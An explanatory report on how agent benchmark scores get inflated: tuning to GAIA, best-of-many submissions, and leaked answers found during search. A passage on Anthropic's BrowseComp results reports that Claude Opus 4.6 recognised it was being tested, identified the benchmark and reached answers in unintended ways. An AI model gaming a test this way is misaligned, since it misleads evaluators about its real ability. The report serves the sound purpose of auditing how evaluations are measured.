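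Open Deep Research's main prompt is also adapted to GAIA, though less obviously. It states that "the answer does exist" and that replies such as "I cannot answer" will not be tolerated. Every GAIA question does have an answer, and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the instruction can only help there. But many real questions have no answer that a search can find, and an agent with this prompt would be more likely to make one up, as Kalai and colleagues argued about scoring rules that reward guessing. The final step still allows "Unable to determine". Hugging Face's code includes another step that would replace this reply with an "educated guess", but it is disabled.

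### Tools for GAIA's sites and files

Developers have also chosen tools to match GAIA's dated questions and attached files. The browser in Hugging Face's *text web browser* can:

- find the copy of a page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, that is closest to a given date;
- limit a web search to one year;
- fetch the transcript of a YouTube video;
- turn the address of a paper's summary page on a popular research site into the address of the full paper.

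All of these tools are general enough for a journalist or historian to use, though an agent built for shopping or travel would probably have others. The team took its browser and file reader, with few changes, from Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent that had scored about 46% on GAIA.

JoyAgent-JDGenie, an agent from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, has 17 file readers for documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images, audio and video. According to *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, its developers kept the kinds of tools that contributed most to success rather than offering as many as possible. *Advanced GAIA Agent*, a hobby project, has 42 tools, including some for chess. It claims 100% on chess questions, but it reports results on only 20 questions in total, so few can have been about chess.

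The choice of search engine can matter as much as the choice of model. JoyAgent scored 75.2% on the public questions with Google, 70.9% with DuckDuckGo, 58.8% with Bing and 68.5% with all three combined. The developers suggest that Google did best because their access to it included filters for date and place, which they call essential for GAIA. People often need to search by date, so the filters are useful outside the test too, but the gap might be much smaller on a test with fewer questions that depend on dates.

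A developer can also raise the score by leaving out a component. When the JoyAgent team added an agent that operated a web browser by clicking through pages, their multi-agent system's GAIA score fell from 70.3% to 58.8% in one arrangement and 52.7% in another. They left the browser agent out of the final design. This did not hurt their score because GAIA's browsing is read-only. On a test that included filling in forms, the simpler system would be at a disadvantage.

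### Hints, votes and training

Developers make some fixes by adding advice to the prompt. Open Deep Research's developers tell the manager to give the search agent plenty of context, particularly when the question concerns a specific period. They also tell it that the search agent can handle complex requests, such as finding the difference between two web pages. JoyAgent's developers wrote guidance on which sources to prefer, when to make a new plan and what to do when sources disagree, and adjusted it as they gained experience with the agent.

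*SCOPE* automates this part of the cycle. While an agent works, a language model reviews its record for errors and inefficient habits and writes new rules into the agent's prompt. Another model classifies each rule as specific to the current task or worth keeping for later ones. Its developers had seen agents keep searching for a single term when the results were poor, even though a synonym might have worked. A baseball statistic, for example, may appear under "walks" or "base on balls". A rule to try synonyms is useful in almost any search, whereas a rule that mentions only walks might help with one question.

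Developers can also combine several models or attempts. JoyAgent can take a vote among three or five agents. In *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an agent can run several copies of itself on a hard part of the task and combine their answers, or have one model check another's work until the answer passes. OpenAI reported that Deep Research scored 72.57% on the public questions. That score combined 64 attempts per question, according to Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*. The agent averaged 67.36% on a single attempt, so combining attempts probably added about five points.

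Red Cell Partners, an investor in the rival company Trase, estimates that those 64 attempts cost $1,100 to $1,300 per question, against about $10 for Trase's agent. Red Cell has a stake in the comparison, but it is right that running so many attempts is expensive. Outside GAIA, users could get the same benefit from voting, at the same high cost.

Extra attempts can also make a complicated design look better than it is. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared three published coding agents with some very simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. One simple agent asked GPT-4 for a new solution whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the best published agent's, and one of the published agents cost more than 50 times as much. The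 gains that developers had credited to planning or reflection could therefore have come largely from trying again.

Finally, developers can train the model itself. GAIA's organisers ask them not to train on the public questions, but Red Cell Partners describes the validation set as questions that "allow participants to train their AI models". It does not say that Trase trained on them. A developer who respects the request can still write thousands of new questions in GAIA's style and train on those. The model may get better at research in general, or it may learn habits that suit GAIA, such as always expecting one short answer. A high score after such training is weaker evidence that the model will do well on unfamiliar work, as with the models trained on Gaia2's scenarios.

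### JoyAgent's public and private scores

JoyAgent's developers are among the few to have published both public and private scores, along with results for alternative designs. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* reports 75.2% pass@1 and 82.4% pass@3 on the public questions, and 67.1% on the private test set.

The final system combines two designs. A single agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. A team of three agents works from a plan, with one agent each for planning, finding information, and reasoning and code. A further model, called the critic, compares parts of their records and writes the final answer in the required format. The developers tried these arrangements on the public questions, with results in percent:

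| Design | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.5 | 84.9 | 75.6 | 30.8 |
| Planning and retrieval agents | 69.9 | 80.6 | 74.4 | 33.5 |
| Planning, retrieval and logic agents | 70.3 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 34.6 |
| The same with a browser agent, first arrangement | 52.7 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 26.9 |
| The same with a browser agent, second arrangement | 58.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 34.3 |
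| Single agent and team of three, with critic | 75.2 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 42.3 |

The combined system got about six more questions right than the single agent. The critic both chooses between answers and formats them, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

The private score is 8.1 points lower than the public one, which might look like the amount by which the developers overfitted to the public questions. There are other possible causes:

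- **Chance.** The standard errors are about 3.4 points for the public score and 2.7 for the private one. For the gap, that gives a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 17.
- **The mix of levels.** The private set has slightly fewer Level 1 questions. If JoyAgent had performed equally well at each level on the private set, it would have scored 74.9%, so this accounts for only 0.3 points.
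- **Harder questions within each level.** Trase's agent scored 70.3% on the public questions and 66.78% on the private ones. Its gap of 3.5 points is in the same direction, but both agents' gaps are too uncertain to show that the private questions are harder.
- **A different set-up.** The developers do not specify whether the private run used exactly the same models, search engine and voting as the best public run. Web pages and search results may also have changed.

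Some overfitting is likely, however. The developers compared six arrangements of agents, four search settings and six models on the same 165 questions, and the published 75.2% is the highest result in all three comparisons. If six designs were equally good and varied from run to run as in the earlier example, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high by luck alone. Choices that suit these particular questions would increase that excess. The 8.1 points are therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate of the overfitting, since most of those points could have other explanations.

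Testing an agent that nobody had tuned on GAIA would help separate these causes. If it also scored about eight points lower on the private questions, that would mean those questions are harder. OpenAI's published results for Deep Research don't allow this comparison because they cover only the public questions, as Hugging Face pointed out.

### The best of many submissions

Private answers prevent a developer from checking individual mistakes, but the score itself still gives something away. Suppose a developer submits the same agent 20 times to a private set of 300 questions, and its true accuracy, the average over many runs, is 85%. If all the questions are equally hard, the standard deviation of one run's score is

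√(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = 2.06 percentage points

The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 submissions of an unchanged agent should therefore score almost 89%, which is about 3.9 points (1.87 × 2.06) above its true accuracy.

The effect is smaller if some questions are harder than others. Suppose the agent always solves 210 of the questions, never solves 15, and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 75. Its true accuracy is still 85%, but only those 75 questions vary from run to run. The standard deviation falls to 1.4 points, and the expected advantage of the best submission falls to 2.6. If the agent always solved the same 255 questions and never solved the rest, submitting it again would not improve its score.

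Developers usually change their agent between submissions. They can keep the changes that coincide with a higher score on the private questions and drop the others. Over many submissions, they would be tuning the agent to those questions, even without seeing the answers.

GAIA's leaderboard shows only each agent's best run, so its scores include the advantage of making several attempts without showing how large that advantage is. The top entry in June 2026, at 93.36%, was named "CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22". If the developer submitted 22 equally good agents, each with a true accuracy of 90%, the best score would be expected to reach about 93%, assuming all questions are equally hard. But the 22 versions may have been internal, or each may have been better than the last. A high version number is a reason to ask how many times the developer submitted, but it doesn't by itself show that the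 score is inflated.

Scores can also rise over repeated submissions because the agent has improved. Trase scored 35.55% when it first topped the leaderboard in September 2024 and later reached 66.78%, a rise of 31 points that luck cannot explain. Red Cell Partners says the company found that network errors had caused some wrong answers on earlier tests and stopped this from recurring. That sounds like an improvement in reliability that customers would notice too.

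Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each on benchmarks other than GAIA and found that many of the developers' reported scores were higher than the best of the five runs. Some scores reported for simpler systems were lower than those systems' worst run, which made the new agents look even better by comparison. Reporting only the best run could produce this pattern, but the researchers also found that some developers had scored their agents incorrectly.

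Developers can easily remove the luck of the best run by running the final version once more and publishing that score, whatever it is. They would need new questions to remove any advantage from having tuned the agent to the old ones.

### What a benchmark should hold out

Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent could, in principle, score 100% on many benchmarks by looking up each question in a stored table of answers. They consider this more serious than test questions appearing in a model's training text, because a developer can program knowledge of the test questions directly into the agent. Keeping the test questions private prevents this kind of tuning, but an agent may still rely on features that the private and public questions share.

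Their rule is that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden part of the test should differ from the part that developers can see. They applied it to 33 agent benchmarks:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What the makers should hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as school arithmetic | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
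| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights | Examples where conditions have changed, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Kapoor and colleagues counted only eight of the 33 benchmarks as having suitable hidden data, including any whose makers had only said they intended to add it. Another 17 had neither hidden data nor a stated plan to add any. The exact counts are open to dispute because the researchers often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), covered only 17 benchmarks.

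The main example is SteP, which led the WebArena leaderboard in 2024. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. SteP solved 35.8% of them, over ten percentage points more than the next agent, by using procedures its developers had written for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. If Reddit changed its address format, the procedure would stop working. *SteP* (2023) reports that a library of 14 procedures covered at least 50 of WebArena's 170 types of request, and that most of the gains came on the shopping and Reddit sites, where coverage was greatest.

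SteP's developers, unlike WebArena's, wanted to show that an agent could solve known tasks by combining simple procedures, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that the design makes sense for that purpose. But the leaderboard can mislead a company that reads it as a ranking of general web agents. Kapoor and colleagues predict that SteP's accuracy would fall drastically on unfamiliar websites. They did not test this, but a rule about Reddit addresses seems unlikely to help on another site.

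*SteP* also contains some evidence that its method can generalize. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, the method had a success rate of 96% after its developers gave it ten demonstrations from only six tasks. It solved the others by breaking them down into steps it already had procedures for. Solving new tasks within one benchmark is a more modest kind of generality than working on new websites.

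A stored table of answers or a hint about one museum would not help an agent with GAIA's private questions, which are new. But the same people wrote them by the same rules as the public questions, with the same answer format, similar attachments and no tasks that require an agent to change a website. Under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, an assistant that is supposed to help with anything also needs a test in other domains.

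"AI Agents That Matter" argues that benchmark makers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a good test is much easier than inspecting every agent. That is fair when a better hidden test set would solve the problem. But if an agent is tuned to GAIA's format, the organisers would have to change the format, and developers could then tune their agents to the new one.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

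Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some methods developers use on GAIA also work elsewhere, but there is much less evidence about individual fixes.

*SCOPE* tested the same rule-writing method on three benchmarks. The table gives pass@2 scores in percent:

| System | GAIA | DeepSearch | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed prompt | 32.73 | 14.00 | 14.23 |
| The same agent with SCOPE | 56.97 | 32.00 | 38.64 |

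SCOPE's developers designed the method after studying failures on GAIA and DeepSearch, another test of web research. They had not studied failures on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, so the 24-point gain there is the best evidence that the method is general. However, SCOPE writes new rules as it works through each benchmark, so the experiment shows that learning from failures works on several benchmarks, but not whether rules learned on GAIA would help on another.

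Nearly half of the gain on GAIA, 10.9 points, came from making the two runs differ, with one aiming for efficiency and the other for thoroughness. A user without the answer key might not get the full benefit, as with any gain in pass@k.

In *MiroFlow*, Su and colleagues used one configuration for every benchmark they tried, including GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam, English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, and the forecasting test FutureX. They report that it matched or beat the best existing agents without task-specific tuning. The configuration puts answers into a fixed format, switches to backup tools after failures and can combine several attempts, so these features do not seem to stop an agent from doing well on a range of tests. But most of the tests involve finding or working out a short answer, so the results are little evidence of how well an agent would manage a calendar or edit a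 long document.

The most successful change to Open Deep Research was having the manager write its actions as Python code instead of JSON, a format for structured data. The system scored 55.15% on GAIA's public questions with code and 33% with JSON, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The change also has support from outside GAIA. Hugging Face's team had adopted code because earlier research found that it reduced the number of steps by about 30% on average. One program can carry out many actions and reuse their results, which should be useful in most long tasks.

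Formatting instructions have had more mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues added standard ones to an agent that searched Wikipedia for the pages needed to answer questions from HotPotQA. Averaged over five runs on 200 questions, the share of questions for which the agent found all the right pages rose from 44.8% to 52.7% with Llama 3 70B but fell from 43.6% to 37.7% with GPT-3.5. A developer who tunes such instructions on one model therefore cannot assume that they will work on another.

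None of these studies measures how removing one fix from an agent tuned on GAIA affects its performance on a different benchmark. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* reports results only on GAIA and leaves transfer to other domains for future research.

### Removing a part and testing elsewhere

Developers could reply that most of their tuning is ordinary engineering. An assistant that finds the right figure but reports it in the wrong unit has failed its user. Developers also have to decide which search engine to pay for, how the agent should read a damaged spreadsheet and what it should do when a website times out. GAIA's organisers seem to agree, since their leaderboard page describes the benchmark as a test of models with added tools, efficient prompting and access to search. On this view, it is inconsistent to praise an agent for using tools well but object to its developers choosing those tools carefully.

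This is a good defence of tuning, but it doesn't show that a particular fix is general. Developers can check by removing the fix and measuring the agent again, both on GAIA and on a different benchmark that nobody used to develop the agent. Suppose a new file reader raises an agent's score on GAIA from 69% to 75%. If it also raises the score on another test with attached files from 55% to 60%, it is a general improvement. If the second score doesn't change, the reader is probably a workaround for GAIA's particular files.

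The second benchmark must be one where the fix could affect the score. A file reader cannot help on a test with no files, so the lack of a gain there would prove nothing. For a step that formats answers, a developer could use one test whose judge model accepts any clear wording and another that requires exact answers in a different format from GAIA's. If scores rose on the exact-answer test but not on the other, the step would be helping the agent follow formats in general, but not find answers. If scores rose only on GAIA, the step would be helping the agent follow only GAIA's format rules.

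Developers can test the effect of a part they left out by adding it back. JoyAgent's developers, for example, could restore the browser agent and compare both versions on tasks that involve filling in forms. If the version with the browser agent did much better, leaving it out would have been a choice that suited GAIA.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar tests for whole agents. It calls for hidden tasks with different websites, types of work and levels of difficulty, and describes transfer to a new environment as the ultimate test. An agent can be tested in the new environment first without preparation and then after seeing a few examples. If it does badly at first but recovers after three examples, it probably just needed to learn the new format. If it still does badly, it may lack the ability.

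Such experiments need more questions than most developers use. If removing a fix changes the result on 15% of questions, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the measured gain has a standard error of about 3.0 points on GAIA's 165 public questions and 1.7 points on a second benchmark with 500. The two gains would have to differ by nearly seven points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging several runs would help, but each run can cost more than $1,000.

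## Answers leaked on the web or already known to the model

An agent can score higher than its search ability justifies, even if nobody has tuned it to the benchmark. During the test, it may open a web page that contains the benchmark's questions or answers. Researchers call this search-time contamination. The model may also have learned the answer in training, or enough to make a good guess, and use the web only to confirm it.

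Testers can check whether an agent needed a leaked page by blocking the page and running the agent again, but this doesn't remove what the model already knew. They can measure that prior knowledge by running the model without any tools, though this won't show what the agent would have found on the web. According to *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), claims about contamination often confuse these questions with a third, whether the testing software itself gave the agent the answer. Its audit of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, found many opportunities for leaks but fewer confirmed cases.

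A model may already know an answer because it memorised the test question or because it has read widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines memorised questions on ordinary tests without search. It rescored four models, giving no credit for questions that each had memorised. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2, the highest of the four, to 68.6, the lowest. Wide reading is harder to judge. It makes a model a better assistant, and recognising the answer to a research question isn't cheating, but the score is then weaker evidence that the model could find something it didn't know.

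### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test whether agents can find obscure information on the web. The writer of each of its 1,266 questions started with an answer and described it through several conditions that only that answer meets. One question asks for the name of a learning institution and gives clues about a three-day event it held in 2002 and its graduation ceremony in 2003. Such clues are hard to search for, but a candidate answer is quick to check, which helps a model that can guess.

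Agents normally take BrowseComp on the live web, where pages and search results change between runs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents, which they built in four steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question along with its answer and told it to find web pages that supported every clue. This failed for 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was unavailable.
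3. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and looked for missing evidence themselves. The work took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.
4. To add misleading documents, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then downloaded up to 100 Google results for each.

The collection has 100,195 documents. The average question has about six that contain evidence and 76 that look relevant but do not help.

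Because every agent searches the same documents, researchers can change only the search engine and compare the results. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer method that matches meanings. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4% with the same change.

### Three grades of leak

Most agents still take their tests on the live web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often such agents find leaks, which they sort into three grades:

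| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result that seems to point to a copy of the benchmark or to an exam site | A list of patterns in web addresses, such as dataset hosts, flashcard sites and benchmark names |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's text or source, but not its answer | The longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, divided by the question's length |
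| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its answer | A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The judge reports an answer leak only if the page copies long passages of the question word for word and gives the correct answer with them. A practice question about a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a medical guideline that the agent could use to work out the answer.

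The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 160 questions from the Medbullets test set. It found 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms, but the check was small, since the judge reported only ten answer leaks in all of Medbullets. On a larger set, MedQA, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it reported. The address patterns are much cruder. They include words such as "quiz", "question" and "test", so some of the pages counted as metadata leaks are probably harmless.

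Wang and colleagues chose six medical test sets because exam sites, forums and flashcard collections often copy medical questions. They ran most of their experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records all its searches. The table's shares of questions with leaks come from the published counts. HLE-149 is a carefully checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

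| Test set | Questions | Any leak | Answer leak | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
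| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. Part of this jump is artificial, because steps where the agent had not yet proposed an answer counted as wrong. However, when the agent retrieved a metadata leak on the same benchmark, its accuracy fell from 28% to 17% one step later.

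### How much leaks raise a score

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE-149. The 4% appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 questions without any leak (20.8%). The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so these cannot have added more than two points. The 20.8% also has a standard error of 4.6 points.

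A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes questions with and without leaks are equally hard. An agent probably searches longer on hard questions, and longer searches turn up more suspicious pages. This could explain why the agent did better on the questions without leaks in MedQA and MedMCQA, where the same calculation would imply that leaks lowered the score.

Running the affected questions again with the leaks blocked gives a better estimate. The inflation is then

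share of questions with a leak × fall in accuracy on those questions once the leak is blocked

Nobody did this for the medical sets, but the published figures give a rough range for MedMCQA. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the 507 questions with answer leaks. Without the leaks, it might have got 84% of them right, as it did on questions with only a metadata leak. It might also have got only 72%, its accuracy on the whole set without web search. The leaks would have added about 2.5 points to its score in the first case and 5.4 in the second. On a widely copied test, the inflation could therefore exceed 4%.

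A high leak rate does not always inflate scores by much. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and its answer 60 times. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so web search as a whole added only two points. Step Deep Research had a leak rate of 9%. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected professional sources rather than the general web, had no leaks.

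Valyu did much worse on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu searches. The paper gives its leak rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another. However, finding the source article is arguably what a search agent should do. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that access to the answer counts as contamination only if it lets a system score without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Opening the original article would then be a leak in a test of medical reasoning, but not in a test of search.

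None of these rates applies directly to GAIA. Most of the medical questions are multiple-choice and come from exams that many websites reproduce, whereas annotators wrote GAIA's questions for the benchmark. GAIA's organisers also withhold the answers to 300 questions, so an agent should rarely find them online. Agents are more likely to find answers to the public questions, and *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* found the address of a known GAIA-derived source in 25 of one agent's 803 stored runs.

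### Claude Opus 4.6 with one agent and with several

Leaks can also affect a comparison between two agent designs that use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported BrowseComp scores of 83.97% for a single agent and 86.81% for a multi-agent system, in which one agent has no search tools and delegates all the research to others. Anthropic lowered both scores in March 2026, after a better check of the records found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

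In the multi-agent system, this check found 11 affected problems out of 1,266. In two of them, the model had worked out that it was taking a test and identified it as BrowseComp, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. Anthropic did not consider this a security problem because it had placed no restrictions on the model's searches. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the system still solved eight, so its score fell by three problems, to 86.57%.

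For the single agent, the check found three affected problems that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without running them again, which lowered the score to 83.73%. The Decoder reports such cases at rates of 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several.

A multi-agent system could encounter more leaks because it searches more. If each search had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up a leaked answer, an agent that makes 24 searches per problem would find one on about 0.24% of problems, and a multi-agent system that makes 87 would find one on about 0.87%. The multi-agent system would gain an advantage even if it were no better at planning or reasoning. The same applies to any design that gets a higher score by searching longer or making more attempts.

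The effect was small in Anthropic's comparison, where the multi-agent system led by 2.84 points both before and after the correction. However, Anthropic corrected the two designs' scores differently. If it had marked all 11 of the multi-agent system's affected problems wrong, as it did with the single agent's three, the lead would have shrunk to 2.21 points.

The difference between the two leak rates is also uncertain. If both designs were equally likely to find leaks, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 11 about 6% of the time. The single agent's count leaves out any cases the earlier check had caught. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the same improved check found nine additional cases with a single agent and 11 cases with several. The correction widened the multi-agent system's lead slightly, from 7.90 points to 8.06.

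Other agents have gained much more from leaks. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, tested five open agents with and without blocks on leaked pages and local answer files, apparently on BrowseComp. All figures are percentages:

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs | The same with leaks blocked | Overall accuracy | The same with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
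| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |

Agents-A1 lost 5.1 points when leaks were blocked, while Apodex-mini lost almost nothing. The order of the five agents stayed the same, but Agents-A1 fell below the researchers' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6% with leaks blocked. Pang and colleagues therefore benefit from the correction, though that is no reason to doubt it. The five agents use different models, so it is unclear from the table whether their scaffolds caused the differences in leak rates.

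### What models can answer without searching

Blocking leaked pages does not affect what a model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes three experiments on this prior knowledge and introduces a benchmark designed to exclude it.

The researchers first gave six models without tools four attempts at each question on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. The average pass@4, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts, was 38.9%. Results for individual models and benchmarks ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, so every model solved at least a fifth of the GAIA questions.

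The 38.9% is a poor estimate of how often these models can answer without search, because they had four chances at each question and were prompted to guess when unsure. Developers often run Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so a high closed-book score on it is unsurprising. Some GAIA questions are puzzles that a model can solve by reasoning alone.

The BrowseComp results are stronger evidence of prior knowledge, since OpenAI designed the questions to require long searches. That knowledge varies a lot between models. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions without tools, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%.

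Two agents can therefore reach similar scores in different ways. On BrowseComp, search raised MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 from 44.5% to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%. MiniMax M2.5 finished ahead, but search closed about 51% of the gap between its closed-book score and 100%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the better searcher, though the evidence is imperfect because the models had different questions left to solve.

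### Searching when the evidence is missing

For the second experiment, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus because it labels the documents that support each answer. They removed those documents and left only the irrelevant and misleading ones. Agents could still search but could not find support for the correct answer.

Average pass@4 across six models was 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% when they searched this reduced collection. Every model did worse with search. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

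*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that they struggle when they find no confirmation. The fall in scores is consistent with this, but the prompts may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that suspected the right answer but found no evidence for it might reasonably have left it out. The published scores do not separate wrong answers from missing ones, so it is unclear how often this happened. People who rely on the answers may even prefer an agent that withholds unsupported guesses.

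The third experiment traced where agents got the ideas for their searches. In more than half of all queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a document. This share rose above 60% later in the runs. When agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

An agent can reasonably start from a guess, since human researchers also form hypotheses and then look for evidence. The low use of retrieved evidence is more worrying, because an agent can find the right page and still keep its original guess.

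### Questions about the previous 90 days

The LiveBrowseComp benchmark has 335 questions that depend on facts published within the 90 days before the researchers built it. They took events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They left out widely reported events, which models might learn about quickly, and events whose details could still change.

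Professional annotators turned these events into questions with several clues. One example from the writing process asks for the title of an art film about diaspora and the search for home. One clue is that its production company is named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, which came out in March 2026.

Each question then went through three checks:

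- **One correct answer.** Verifiers followed the evidence and tested rival answers that four models had produced in eight attempts each.
- **Difficulty.** Three people tried to solve the question. The team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.
- **Dependence on recent facts.** Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the team dropped the question if they found substitutes for all of them.

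Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows results with search, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp, % | Rank | LiveBrowseComp, % | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 1 | 41.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 2 | 43.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 3 | 41.4 | 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 4 | 33.9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 5 | 40.0 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 6 | 31.7 | 8 |
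| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 7 | 38.3 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 8 | 30.5 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 9 | 28.0 | 11 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 10 | 28.5 | 10 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 11 | 37.6 | 6 |

All the models used the same scaffold, so differences in scaffolding do not explain the changes in rank. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions without tools, came last on LiveBrowseComp.

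*LiveBrowseComp* overstates its case in claiming that rankings on older tests no longer reliably predict performance on the new one. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the same three models lead both. Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The correlation among the other ten models is about 0.9. For comparison, the correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart is 0.87.

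Most scores were 23 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers had a separate group of people attempt both benchmarks, with at least two hours on a question before they could give up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, which is good evidence that the two are about equally hard for people. Still, the drop doesn't measure prior knowledge alone. The agents all used one search service, which may have covered recent pages less well than older ones, making the new questions harder for them. Leaked answers could also have raised the BrowseComp scores, since that benchmark had been public for about a year.

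### Remedies and their costs

Blocking websites is the easiest remedy for leaked pages. *MCP-Flow* (2025) tested an agent on GAIA and deleted the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from its search queries. This prevents the agent from searching for the benchmark by name, but not from finding a copy by accident. Pang and colleagues also filter search results and stop the agent from opening known dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address that contains a benchmark's name. Such broad rules can hide useful pages, since an agent might need GitHub to look up a fact about a piece of software.

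A list of blocked sites also misses any copy of the answers that its makers don't know about, so the agent's records need to be reviewed as well. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined a blocklist with a review in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every run and people checked the ones it flagged. A later version of this review found three cases that the first had missed.

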